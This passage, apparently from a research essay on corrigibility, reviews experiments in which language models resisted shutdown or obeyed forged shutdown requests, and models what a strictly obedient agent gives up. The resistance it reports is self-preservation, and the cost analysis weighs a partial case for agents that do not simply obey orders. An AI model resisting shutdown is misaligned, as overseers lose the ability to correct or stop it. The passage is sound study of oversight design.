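In the gridworld experiment, an agent learned a route on a 10-by-12 grid before Overman and Bayati put lava across the route in three places. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not where the goal was, and corrected the agent with random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15 percent to none after 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the agent was asking the human 28 percent of the time. A second experiment trained two language models, one of which played the human, on 144 tool-use scenarios, so neither experiment tested oversight by a real person.

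### Tests on language models

Rates of acceptance vary widely across recent tests. In a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Thorstad replies that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the results for the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, clearer instructions eliminated non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 trials with seven models that could check whether a request was genuine. Across three sets of software tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of trials. The highest rate for any model on one set was 11.7 percent, which rose to 47.5 percent without the check. Some of the most compliant models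 were also easy to stop by mistake, and one obeyed 26 of 32 forged requests. Biyani and colleagues varied how far into a recorded task the request arrived, but they note that this doesn't measure how much work was done. None of these tests varies how much the model could still learn by continuing, so they can't show whether the value of learning affects compliance.

### What obedience gives up

An agent that obeys every order also obeys mistaken ones, and the overseer then loses learning that they too would have valued. Suppose the agent and the overseer have the same rewards and belief in the running example, and the overseer stops every bad machine and a fraction e of good ones. Before the overseer inspects anything, a trial after an order has an expected gain of 0.9e/(1 − g) from good machines and an expected loss of 1 from bad ones. If the gain is larger, the overseer loses the difference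 by having an agent that obeys instead of one that listens.

| Error rate of the command | Loss at a discount factor of 0.9 | Loss at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 17 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 44 |

Obedience loses nothing when the overseer is careful or the horizon is short. It loses a lot when a patient agent has an overseer who often stops good machines, but even then it protects against an agent that reasons badly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the overseer's error rate is 10 percent. An agent that always obeys earns 81 on average, and a sound agent that listens earns 89. But a faulty agent that ignores both orders and bad results, and so never stops, earns 90 − 100 = −10. The overseer does better with the obedient design if the chance of such a fault is above about 8 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, that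 threshold falls to about 3.5 percent.

Some of these designs also give the agent no reason to pass on what it has learned. Suppose the agent finds that its machine is bad and expects that it may soon be shut down and replaced. A note about the machine would save the successor from repeating the trial and losing 10. An agent built on utility indifference wouldn't give up even 0.1 to write the note, because it plans as if the shutdown will never come. An agent built with the corrigibility transformation has the same problem, because it makes predictions as if it will reject every update. An overseer who wants such notes has to reward the agent for writing them while it is still running.

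When a design makes the agent wait for approval, the overseer decides whether to learn. In Nayebi's scheme, the agent runs the machine only if the overseer agrees. An overseer who looks only one period ahead will therefore refuse the trial and lose the 8 it was worth, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.
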